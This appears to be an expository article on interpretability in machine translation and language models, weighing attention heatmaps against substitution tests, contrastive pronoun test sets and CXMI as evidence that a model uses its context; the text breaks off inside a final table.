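# Attention weights and substitution tests as evidence that a sequence model uses its context

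## Attention, context and what counts as an explanation

A sequence model is a neural network that produces output, such as a translation, a summary or the next words of a conversation, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Since the mid-2010s most such models have contained an attention mechanism, which assigns a weight to each part of the input at every step and mixes the parts in those proportions. The weights are easy to extract and draw, and people soon took them as a sign of what a model had relied on. Another way to find out is to change the relevant words in the input and see whether the output changes. The two checks measure different things because of how these models generate text.

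### Producing text one token at a time

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write the product as

$$P(x) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

The formula is the same for a translation model, except that every factor also depends on the source sentence. Each factor corresponds to one decoding step. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a rule picks one (for example, the most likely one or a random draw), and the chosen token is added to the input for the next step.

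In an encoder-decoder translator, one network, the encoder, turns the source sentence into vectors, and another, the decoder, generates the translation from them. Early encoders passed on a single vector of fixed length, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck and had the encoder keep one vector per source word instead. Two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one position at a time and carry a vector forward, run through the sentence from opposite ends. The encoder's vector for a word joins the vectors that the two networks carry at that word. Researchers call such a vector a hidden state. It belongs to one position but contains information about the whole sentence, mostly about the neighbouring words.

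At each step, the decoder computes a new weighted average of these hidden states and uses it to help choose the next word. In models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the English-to-French BLEU score (a standard measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. Long sentences improved the most. At the end of one long sentence, the older system translated "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" into French for "based on his state of health", while the new system translated the phrase correctly.

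A decoder-only model processes the prompt and output as one sequence, without a separate encoder, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call this the dominant design for large language models, though they found that encoder-decoder models hold up surprisingly well at sizes up to about 8 billion parameters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes encoder-decoder models as still useful for structured tasks where input and output are clearly separate.

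### Tokens that need distant context

The context a token needs may be the next word, or it may be a sentence or more away. To translate "the man" into French, a model has to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the following word, "homme", requires "l'". English "they" becomes "ils" or "elles" according to the gender of a noun that may have appeared only earlier in the text. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about people at a hotel, which the model translates with "elles" when it has the preceding text and with "ils" when it has only the current sentence. Both translations are good French, and nothing in the sentence itself shows that "ils" is wrong.

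*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) describes a systematic search for such words. For each of 14 target languages, its authors trained a small model on TED talks with anywhere from zero to three preceding sentences of the translation as context. They then scored each word $y_i$ by how much the context $C$ raised its probability, given the source sentence $x$ and the words already produced:

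$$\log \frac{P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x,\,C)}{P(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,x)}$$

Pronouns scored high, as expected. So did words that mark formality, such as French "votre" for "your", and verb forms, since Spanish has six forms for the past where English has one. Ellipsis was another case. In Turkish, "I don't" after a sentence about people who know something has to become "I don't know", so the verb must come from the previous sentence. The last group involved consistency, since a document should use one translation for the same thing.

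Most tokens don't need a long context. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three open language models only the last 32 tokens of a text, then lengthened the excerpt until the model predicted the next token correctly and by a clear margin. For 75 to 80% of sequences, in texts of up to about 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough. They counted only cases that the model got right with the full text, so the figure leaves out the hardest tokens and may overstate how often a short context is enough. When they measured how much text the model needed to reproduce its probabilities for all possible next tokens, more sequences needed a long excerpt, though short ones were still more common.

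*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn tokens with longer dependencies steadily later in training. It defines a token's dependency length as the shortest context that recovers 90% of the model's full-context performance on that token.

A translation model could ignore every earlier sentence and lose very little on an average quality score, because so few words depend on those sentences. The 2021 search found that common context-aware translation models were only marginally better than models with no context. Testing whether a model uses its context therefore requires looking at the tokens that depend on it.

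### Score, softmax, weighted average

Attention takes three steps. The first compares a vector for the current decoding step, the query, with a vector for each available position, the key, and yields one score $e_j$ per position. The second, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The third multiplies each position's value vector $v_j$ by its weight and adds up the results:

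$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is about (0.76, 0.33). Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. The softmax of finite scores never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every position contributes a little. To exclude a position, programmers set its score to minus infinity, which is how masking keeps a decoder from using tokens it has not produced yet.

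There are two common ways to compute the score. Bahdanau and colleagues used an additive one, a small neural network with learned parameters $w$, $W$ and $U$, applied to the decoder's previous state $s$ and the hidden state $h_j$ of source position $j$:

$$e_j = w^\top \tanh(W s + U h_j)$$

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, used the scaled dot product of the query $q$ and the key $k_j$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each:

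$$e_j = \frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension $d$ of the vectors. If the entries of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so at $d = 64$ its standard deviation is 8. Scores that far apart put nearly all the weight on one position, which makes the gradients that training uses to adjust parameters almost vanish. Even doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first weight from 0.67 to 0.87. In practice the two scores usually give similar results, and the dot product is faster.

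More important for interpretation, the two models differ in how they form keys and values. The 2014 translator uses the hidden state $h_j$ as both. The 2017 model computes them separately, with different learned parameters, so the vector that sets a position's weight differs from the vector that the weight multiplies.

### Heads and layers

The 2017 model was the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It dropped the recurrent networks, so information passes between positions only through attention. Self-attention connects tokens within one sequence, which is the source in the encoder and the output produced so far in the decoder. Cross-attention connects the output to the source, as in the 2014 translator. A decoder-only model has only masked self-attention.

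Each attention layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters and attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer and combined their outputs with another learned transformation. They stacked six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, each working on the vectors from the layer below. Every layer also contains a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Residual connections in every layer add a component's input to its output, so a position's own vector passes upward whatever the attention weights are.

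A transformer produces many sets of attention weights. For each output token, the original model computes 48 sets of cross-attention weights (six layers times eight heads) and another 48 sets over the output so far. Anyone who shows a single set has picked one head or taken an average.

From the second layer on, a transformer's attention weights apply to hidden states that already contain information from other positions. In the recurrent translator, this is true from the start. A weight of 0.67 on the third position therefore applies to the vector stored there, and doesn't measure how much of that vector comes from the third word.

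### Two questions about context

Here, a model relies on its context if a different context would have changed its output or made that output less probable. A researcher can test this by changing the input and observing the output, without examining the model's internals. Such a test can show that the model relies on its context without showing whether its attention weights, which are internal, identify the part it used. A translation model may well depend on an earlier sentence to produce the French pronoun "elles" while giving its largest attention weight to a comma. It can also give the largest weight to the right noun when it would have produced "elles" anyway, because of patterns learned in training.

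Sarti and colleagues make a related distinction between when context affects a model's output and which parts of the context affect it, and they note that researchers usually study the two separately. Their method first flags the output tokens whose probabilities shift when the context is removed, then traces each flagged token back to particular words in the context.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a case in which a language model's behaviour varied but its average attention weights hardly did. The model was instructed not to produce a certain word and sometimes produced it anyway. In the setting with the most failures, the average weight on the forbidden word within the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly indicate whether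 the model uses the information. The reported weights are averages over heads and layers, though, so they could hide a difference confined to a few heads.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The claim that attention weights "explain" an output can mean two things. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can be either one without the other. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

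Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) use the same pair of terms in *Is Attention Explanation?*, their survey of the debate. They add that an explanation has to be understandable to someone, since otherwise the most faithful explanation of a model would be the model itself. They also distinguish local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour as a whole. The debate over attention is mostly about local explanations.

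People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because the correct answers would have nicer-looking explanations, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached its answers. The same caution applies to comparing explanations with the words that human annotators marked as relevant, since the model may have used quite different ones. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights and found that the alignments agreed well with intuition, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

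Faithfulness therefore needs indirect tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the ones in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If they predict alike but their explanations differ, the method of explanation is unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that vary widely across such inputs are then suspect.
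- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. If so, erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest should change the output.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all of these assumptions. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result, which counts against the first assumption. Independence is doubtful in language, because "not" changes the meaning of "good". Still, much of the disagreement over attention arises because researchers accept different assumptions. This includes the dispute between *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019).

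Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. That seems right, but they leave it to the field to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

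### Three measures

Experiments on attention need a number for how far a prediction moved, how far the weights moved, and how well two orderings of the input words agree. Jain and Wallace used these three:

- Total variation distance compares two predictions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, and runs from 0 to 1. A classifier that goes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 has moved by 0.3.
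- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two sets of attention weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, through their midpoint $m = (\alpha+\beta)/2$. It equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln(\alpha_j/m_j) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_j \ln(\beta_j/m_j)$, which is 0 for identical weights and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when the two sets share no position. Reversing the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives about 0.25.
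- Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same words. It is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means full agreement and 0 no correspondence. For the reversed weights it is −1.

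## How attention heatmaps are made and read

An attention heatmap is a grid of the attention weights from one run of a model, usually with a row for each output token and a column for each input token. The 2014 translator produces one grid per sentence, and a transformer produces one for every head.

### From weights to a picture

For a translation model, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a source sentence, with the option to return attention weights switched on.
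2. At each decoding step, store the weight vector, which has one entry per source token.
3. Stack the vectors in order. With $m$ output tokens and $n$ source tokens they form a matrix $A$ of $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on source token $j$ at step $i$.
4. Write the tokens along the edges and shade each cell by its value.

With made-up weights, the matrix for "the man slept" and its French translation might be:

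| | the | man | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| l' | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| homme | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| dormait | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

The softmax makes each row sum to 1, but the column totals vary, from 0.67 for "the" to 1.38 for "man". For a long input, such as a news article, some researchers colour the text itself by these column totals instead of drawing a grid. The coloured text is easier to read, but it doesn't show which output word each weight belonged to.

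Many researchers run open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its *Transformers documentation* lists the attention weights as an optional output. The library can compute attention in several ways, and *Attention backends* explains the setting that selects one. The choice matters because some fast methods, such as FlashAttention, never store the whole attention matrix. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore recompute the weights they need from the hidden states.

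The choice of shading scale also affects what a reader can see. A few tokens often receive most of the weight, so on a linear scale the rest of the map is nearly one colour. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, take logarithms first, which makes faint cells easier to see without changing the ranking of the weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide each head's weights by that head's largest weight in some of their figures. This makes each head's pattern easy to see, but the darkest shade may stand for a weight of 0.9 in one head and 0.05 in another.

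### The plots of 2014

Bahdanau and colleagues published four heatmaps from their translator, with the English source along the horizontal axis and the French output down the vertical axis. Shades run from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. They describe the first sentence as arbitrary and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words. Many later papers selected their examples less carefully.

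Most of the light cells lie along the diagonal because English and French word order is largely the same. The best-known exception is "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne". For "zone", the model put its weight on "Area", skipping "European" and "Economic". For the next two French words, the weight moved back one word at a time, to "Economic" and then "European".

Another plot includes "the man", translated as "l'homme". A conventional word-by-word alignment would link "the" to "l'" and "man" to "homme", which doesn't help in choosing the French article because it depends on the noun that follows. The model instead spread its weight for "l'" over both English words, and Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that this let it choose the correct article.

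The plot doesn't establish that the weight on "man" helped the model choose "l'", though it may have. The hidden state for "the" already contains information about "man", so the model might have produced "l'" from that vector alone.

### A comparison with word alignments

Four plots could look sensible by chance. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention weights with the output of fast-align, a separate statistical program that links each word of a translation to the corresponding source words. They used it to align the input and output of each of six translation models from the University of Edinburgh.

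The models worked on word pieces, but fast-align worked on whole words, so Koehn and Knowles had to merge cells. They added the weights for the pieces of each source word and averaged the rows for the pieces of each output word, which kept the sum of each row at 1. If the two pieces of an output word have weights of 0.6 and 0.2 on the same source word, the merged weight is 0.4. Adding the rows instead would give output words with more pieces a larger total weight.

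They then computed two scores. The match score is the share of output words whose largest attention weight was on the source word that fast-align had linked to them. If an output word had n linked source words, those had to have the n largest weights. The probability mass score is the total weight on an output word's linked source words, averaged over output words. Both scores exclude output words without a link.

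| Other language | Match score, into English | Match score, from English | Probability mass, into English | Probability mass, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 78.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| German | 14.9% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 63.2% |
| Russian | 72.5% | 73.4% | 65.0% | 64.1% |

The attention weights of five of the models match fast-align's word alignments for roughly three words in four. The German-to-English model's weights hardly match, though it translated well. In the example Koehn and Knowles plotted, its weights were all off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation. They had seen an equally large divergence with other training data, so it was probably not the result of a single unusual training run. The model may have learned to get information about each word from the hidden state of its neighbour. The weights would then work well for translation, but anyone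 who took the heatmap's column labels literally would be wrong about which words the model was using.

The match score is limited as evidence because fast-align estimates which words translate each other, and a model may need other words too. Koehn and Knowles point out that the right translation of a verb can depend on its subject and object. Attention weight on those words would lower the score even if the model was using them correctly.

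### Choices in a transformer

With a transformer, the researcher first chooses which layer and head to plot. The usual shortcut in translation research is to average the heads of one layer. The researcher also has to decide which text goes down the side of the heatmap and which token each row belongs to.

An attention heatmap can be made for the model's own output or for a fixed reference translation. Researchers who compare attention with alignments made by hand need the reference, because the annotators aligned that text. They feed its words to the decoder one at a time, whatever the model would have chosen. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) calls this forced decoding and describes it as the typical approach.

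Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, give an example where the reference translation differs from the model's own. The reference begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", and the model's translation begins "Mr, ladies and gentlemen". A heatmap of the reference has a row for "Commissioner", a word the model did not produce, so a heatmap meant to explain the model's actual output should be made from that output.

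Each row of a heatmap can be labeled with either of two tokens. At step $i$, the decoder takes in the previous token, $y_{i-1}$, and predicts the next one, $y_i$. Most heatmaps label row $i$ with the predicted token. *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues for the input token, because the model computes the weights before it predicts the next token. If two continuations are possible and they translate different source words, the row has the same weights for both.

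They tested the idea on ordinary six-layer transformers, averaging the heads within each layer. They measured alignment error rate, which is 0 when the alignment fully matches hand-made links. For German to English, the fifth layer had an error rate of 33.3% with the usual labels. With the labels shifted by one position, the third layer had an error rate of 20.9%, but rates in the upper layers passed 80%. Lower layers mostly track the token just fed in, while the fifth is best at tracking the token about to be produced.

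Averaging over all layers mixes the two. For French and English, shifted labels gave an error rate of 6.6% with the best layers and 55.1% with the average of all six, after the alignments from both translation directions were merged. A reader who saw only the averaged weights would conclude that the model had learned almost nothing about which words correspond.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà object that shifted labels show how the model represents a word it has already produced, but show little about which source words influenced the next one. They therefore keep the usual labels and accept messier maps. In their maps, 60.6% of the alignment errors were rows whose largest weight fell on the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker, tokens that pass on very little information. Their choice seems better for studying what a model relied on.

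In a decoder-only model, the same sequence runs along both axes, and masking leaves the upper right triangle empty. Software normally labels each row with the input token, so the weights the model used to produce a given word are in the row of the token before it. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) distinguish a token's position as input from the position where it is predicted by writing "+1" after the token when they mean its input position.

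### Heads that specialise in summarisers

Attention heatmaps are harder to judge for summaries than for translations, because the words of a summary don't correspond one by one to words in the article. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?*, studied a news-summarising transformer with four layers of eight heads in both the encoder and the decoder. They coloured each word of an article by the total attention weight it received over the whole summary.

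Most encoder heads concentrated on neighbouring words. Some decoder heads seemed to pick out places, people, organisations or days of the week, though nobody had trained them to. But in many articles the pattern was much less obvious. One head that seemed to focus on names did not do so in a story about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong. Baan and colleagues warned that published heatmaps are usually "cherry picked" and that the patterns they show may not hold for other inputs.

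They therefore replaced inspection with three measurements over 1,000 articles: how often a head's largest weight fell on a neighbouring token, how far its weights favoured particular parts of speech, and how much weight went to names. The heads did specialise, but only partly. Names made up about 10% of the tokens and received about 30% of the weight in the most specialised heads, with the rest going to other tokens. A second model, identical except for its random starting parameters, had no head that specialised in places.

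The group next tested whether these heads mattered for the summaries. In *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2019), they switched off one head at a time and scored the results with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. No single head made a statistically significant difference, except one specially trained to copy words from the article. They then let the model remove heads during further training. It removed 34 of 64, including the one for places, and its score fell from 38.76 to 38.67.

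The head for places may still have contributed to the summaries. Other heads may have taken over its function, especially since the model could retrain while it was losing heads. ROUGE-1 is also poorly suited to detecting the head's contribution, because a wrong place name changes only a word or two of a summary. But the experiments do show that a striking heatmap is not enough to conclude that the summaries depend on a head.

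Baan and colleagues also tried to make the heatmaps cleaner by replacing the softmax with sparsemax, a function that can give weights of exactly zero. In the encoder, 97% of the weights went to zero with almost no loss in quality. In a version that also used sparsemax in most of the decoder, the heads looked more specialised. Yet the researchers could remove even more heads from that version, 43 of 64, so a heatmap that is easier to read is not necessarily a better guide to what the model depends on.

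### Models with hundreds of heads

A current language model produces too many heatmaps for anyone to inspect them all. Katzy and colleagues got 720 maps from a single run of the smallest model in StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, and 1,920 from a run of the largest. Long outputs also make each map larger. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined written reasoning that averaged 4,208 tokens. At that length, one head's grid has more than 17 million cells.

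The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a tool that gives an overview by displaying the attention maps of all layers and heads on one screen, and cautions against treating the weights as faithful explanations. Another kind of overview is a grid with one cell per head, shaded by a summary number. *RECAP* (2026) uses such a grid for models that reason about images, to show which heads account for the moments when attention returns to the image. In every model, ten heads, at most 4% of the total, carried at least 53% of that signal.

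Researchers also make coarser maps. For each pair of sentences, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between their tokens, which gives a grid of about 144 by 144 for a typical response. For each head, they measured how much attention every sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They picked out the heads that concentrated on a few sentences by using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest. Heads that scored high on one half of the problems tended to score high on the other half (a correlation of 0.67), so the selection was not just noise.

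Other groups select heads by different criteria:

- *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) looks for heads with low entropy, meaning that their weights are concentrated on few tokens. A small set of these focused mostly on the answer within the supplied text.
- *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) turns each map into marked and unmarked cells and scores it for diagonal, vertical and horizontal lines.
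- Katzy and colleagues trained an image model on the maps and let a program group similar ones. They also fed StarCoder2 random tokens as a control. Few clear patterns appeared, though one map still closely resembled those from real code.

Using the groups that Katzy and colleagues found, a classifier could tell correct code completions from wrong ones with 55 to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers still present the method as a way to find patterns worth studying, and leave explanation to other techniques.

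Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose heads by what the heads predict, whereas all these methods choose them by how their maps look. In one example, a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football report. One head puts high weights on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two others put high weights on seemingly unrelated words. The plain average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

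So they learned a coefficient for each head. They took 2,000 examples, hid random parts of each input 32 times, and recorded how the probability of the response changed. They then fitted the coefficients so that the weighted sum of attention would predict those changes. On new examples, the weighted sum did about as well as methods that hide parts of each new input many times, even for a model where the plain average across heads did badly. Attention weights can evidently contain good information about which parts of the input a model relies on, but learning the coefficients took 64,000 extra runs of the model.

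Papers still use single heatmaps as illustrations. *FROST* (2026) plots a reasoning model's attention on one sample question from a set of school mathematics problems. The weights are fairly even in the shallow layers and more concentrated in the deeper ones, which the paper takes to suggest that the model progressively refines its focus towards the most relevant parts. One question is weak evidence for this, and concentrated weights may not fall on the relevant parts.

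### What the grid leaves out

A correctly labelled heatmap accurately records where a head placed its weight at each step. It can be used to compare heads, notice that a model's weights are off by one, or choose which words to test. But it shows only a single run, and whether the model relies on its context depends on what it would have done in another run with a different context.

Maka and colleagues found heads whose high attention weight on a relevant word had no clear effect on the model's accuracy. In EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, for example, the ninth head of layer 14 puts a high average weight on the source pronoun when the model chooses its translation. They forced that weight to values from 0.01 to 0.99, and none of these changed the model's accuracy in choosing the right pronoun by a statistically significant amount. They suspect that other heads do the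 same job, which a heatmap of this head could not show.

The heatmap for "l'homme" shows that some of the attention weight for "l'" fell on "man", but it doesn't show whether the noun determined the article. Testing that requires replacing "man" with "woman" and checking whether the model writes "la".

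## Changing the input to test whether the context is used

In a substitution test, the researcher changes one part of the input, such as "man" to "woman", keeps the rest of the input and the model the same, and measures how much the output changes. This test works on any model whose output probabilities are available.

For a token $y_t$, an original input $x$ and an altered input $x'$, the effect is

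$$\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x) \;-\; \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x')$$

Both terms use the same earlier output tokens. If the model wrote each translation freely, it might phrase the second one differently, and the two probabilities would no longer be for the same choice.

### The tired animal and the wide street

*Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a Google blog post, gives the best-known example. It compares the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" with a version that ends in "wide". In the first, "it" refers to the animal, and in the second, to the street. "Animal" is masculine in French and "rue" (street) is feminine, so the right pronoun is "il" in the first translation and "elle" in the second. Google's transformer chose the right pronoun in both, but the version of Google Translate then in use did not.

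A researcher could alter the last word in several ways:

| Change | The sentence ends | Right pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| None | too tired | il |
| Deletion | too | unclear |
| Random replacement | too Thursday | unclear |
| Minimal swap | too wide | elle |
| Control swap | too exhausted | il |

Deleting the word or replacing it at random can show that it made some difference, but the resulting sentence is broken and has no right answer, and the model may be reacting to that. The minimal swap is more informative because we can predict which way the output should move. The control swap shows how much the pronoun's probability moves when the word changes but the right answer stays the same.

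Suppose the model gives these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Last word | il | elle |
|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| wide | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| exhausted | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With two candidates, a convenient measure is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The odds for "il" are 9 to 1 with "tired" and 1 to 4 with "wide", so they fall by a factor of 36 and the log-odds shift by $\ln 36 \approx 3.58$. Replacing "tired" with "exhausted" changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.23 and shifts the log-odds by 0.20. The model is somewhat sensitive to the choice of word, but the swap to "wide", which changes the meaning, has an effect nearly 18 times as large. Without the "exhausted" control, a reader couldn't tell whether 3.58 was a large shift for this model.

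Google also published a heatmap of one of the eight attention heads in the encoder's last layer. When the model computed its final vector for "it", this head put weight on both nouns, in different proportions in the two sentences. Uszkoreit wrote that the amount of attention "reflects its choice in the different contexts".

The output and the head's weights both changed with the last word, but this doesn't prove that the head determined the output. The other heads and the decoder also had access to that word, and the decoder can use the hidden state of "tired" or "wide" directly. The head may have resolved what "it" referred to, or its weights may have changed because other parts of the network had already done so.

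### Contrastive test sets

A model can get one pair of sentences right by luck, so translation researchers built test sets with hundreds or thousands of examples. In a contrastive test set, the model receives the context, the source sentence and two or more finished translations that differ only in the word that depends on the context. The model assigns a probability to each translation instead of generating its own, and its score is the share of examples in which the right translation gets the highest probability.

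Müller, Rios and colleagues introduced a test set for English-to-German translation, now known as ContraPro, in *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018). It contains 12,000 uses of "it" from film and television subtitles, 4,000 for each of the German pronouns "er", "sie" and "es". Each wrong translation is a copy of the right one with the pronoun replaced. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, the noun that "it" refers to is in the previous sentence in 58% of cases.

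A model that always prefers "es" scores one third on ContraPro. A model can score higher without using the previous sentences, because the current sentence may contain a clue. For example, "It barked all night" is probably about a dog, and "Hund" is masculine. Scoring the same examples again without the context shows how many answers change.

A smaller English-French set by Rachel Bawden and colleagues builds the substitution into the examples. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* describes four versions of each example, in which the sentence with "it" stays the same but the translation of the previous sentence varies. Two of these translations are acceptable and two are inaccurate, and each pair has one masculine noun and one feminine noun. The model has to choose "il" after a masculine noun and "elle" after a feminine one. Since the same sentence appears with both answers, a model that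 ignores the context scores 50%, even if it strongly favors one pronoun.

Contrastive test sets can reveal differences between systems that an ordinary quality score misses. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Repair for Neural Machine Translation*, compared three English-Russian systems on four such sets. Every candidate translation is plausible when its sentence is read alone, and only the surrounding sentences rule out the wrong ones. The largest set, with 3,000 examples, tests whether the translation of "you" stays consistently formal or informal. Another 2,000 examples test whether a name keeps the same translation. Two sets of 500 cover ellipsis. In one, the right verb has to come from an earlier sentence. For "No one believed me. But she did", a system without context used the Russian verb for "said".

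| System | BLEU | Formality of "you" | Names | Ellipsis, noun forms | Ellipsis, verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 33.91 | 50.0% | 45.9% | 53.0% | 28.4% |
| CADec | 33.86 | 81.6% | 58.1% | 72.2% | 80.0% |
| DocRepair | 34.60 | 91.8% | 80.6% | 86.4% | 75.2% |

CADec and DocRepair both revise a first-draft translation using neighbouring sentences. CADec has a slightly lower BLEU score than the system without context, but it is 31.6 points better at keeping "you" consistent. DocRepair's accuracy on "you" falls from 94.8% when the relevant sentence is next to the current one to 87.7% when it is three sentences away.

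*When Does Translation Require Context?* argues that these sets measure only the phenomena their creators thought of. A model might use context in some other way that the sets would not detect. Scoring a sentence also differs from writing one, since a model may rank the right pronoun first in a prepared sentence that it would never have produced itself.

### The average gain from context

Conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI) avoids choosing phenomena in advance by counting every word. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, take $N$ source sentences $x$ with their reference translations $y$ and contexts $C$, and average the gain in log-probability that the context brings:

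$$\mathrm{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log p\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}, C^{(i)}\big) - \log p\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

CXMI is positive when the context makes the reference translations more probable on average, and negative when it makes them less probable. The 2021 search for context-dependent words used the same difference for one word at a time.

Both probabilities should come from the same model. With two models, the gain could come from differences in architecture, training or random starting parameters. Fernandes and colleagues therefore trained a single transformer on contexts of varying length, so that it could translate with or without context. For English to German, the first sentence of context brought most of the gain, and further sentences added less and less. Earlier sentences of the translation helped more than earlier sentences of the source.

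They then checked CXMI against ContraPro by correlating each example's CXMI with whether the model picked the right pronoun with the context and the wrong one without it. The correlation was modest, at about 0.37, but CXMI adds up the effect on every word of the sentence, while ContraPro tests only one pronoun.

The averaging also makes CXMI easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the context raises the probability of one pronoun from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes nothing else in the sentence. The gain for that sentence is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If only one sentence in twenty contains such a pronoun, CXMI is about 0.07. CXMI can therefore be close to zero even when the model relies heavily on context for a few words.

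A positive value is also ambiguous, because almost any earlier text from the same document shows the topic and style. The text may even help for reasons unrelated to its content. *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2025) cites earlier findings that context-aware translators can be insensitive to whether their context is relevant. A researcher can check for this by replacing the context with sentences from a different document. If the gain remains, it didn't depend on what the original context said.

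### Swaps that should change nothing

The invented control in the animal example had very little effect on the pronoun, but real translation models can be much less stable. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, trained English-Dutch transformers and swapped British words for American ones with the same meaning, such as "aubergine" for "eggplant" or "doughnut" for "donut". They used 20 pairs and counted a translation as consistent only if the swap left it unchanged.

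| Test sentences | 1 million training pairs | About 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from simple templates | 49% | 67% | 76% |
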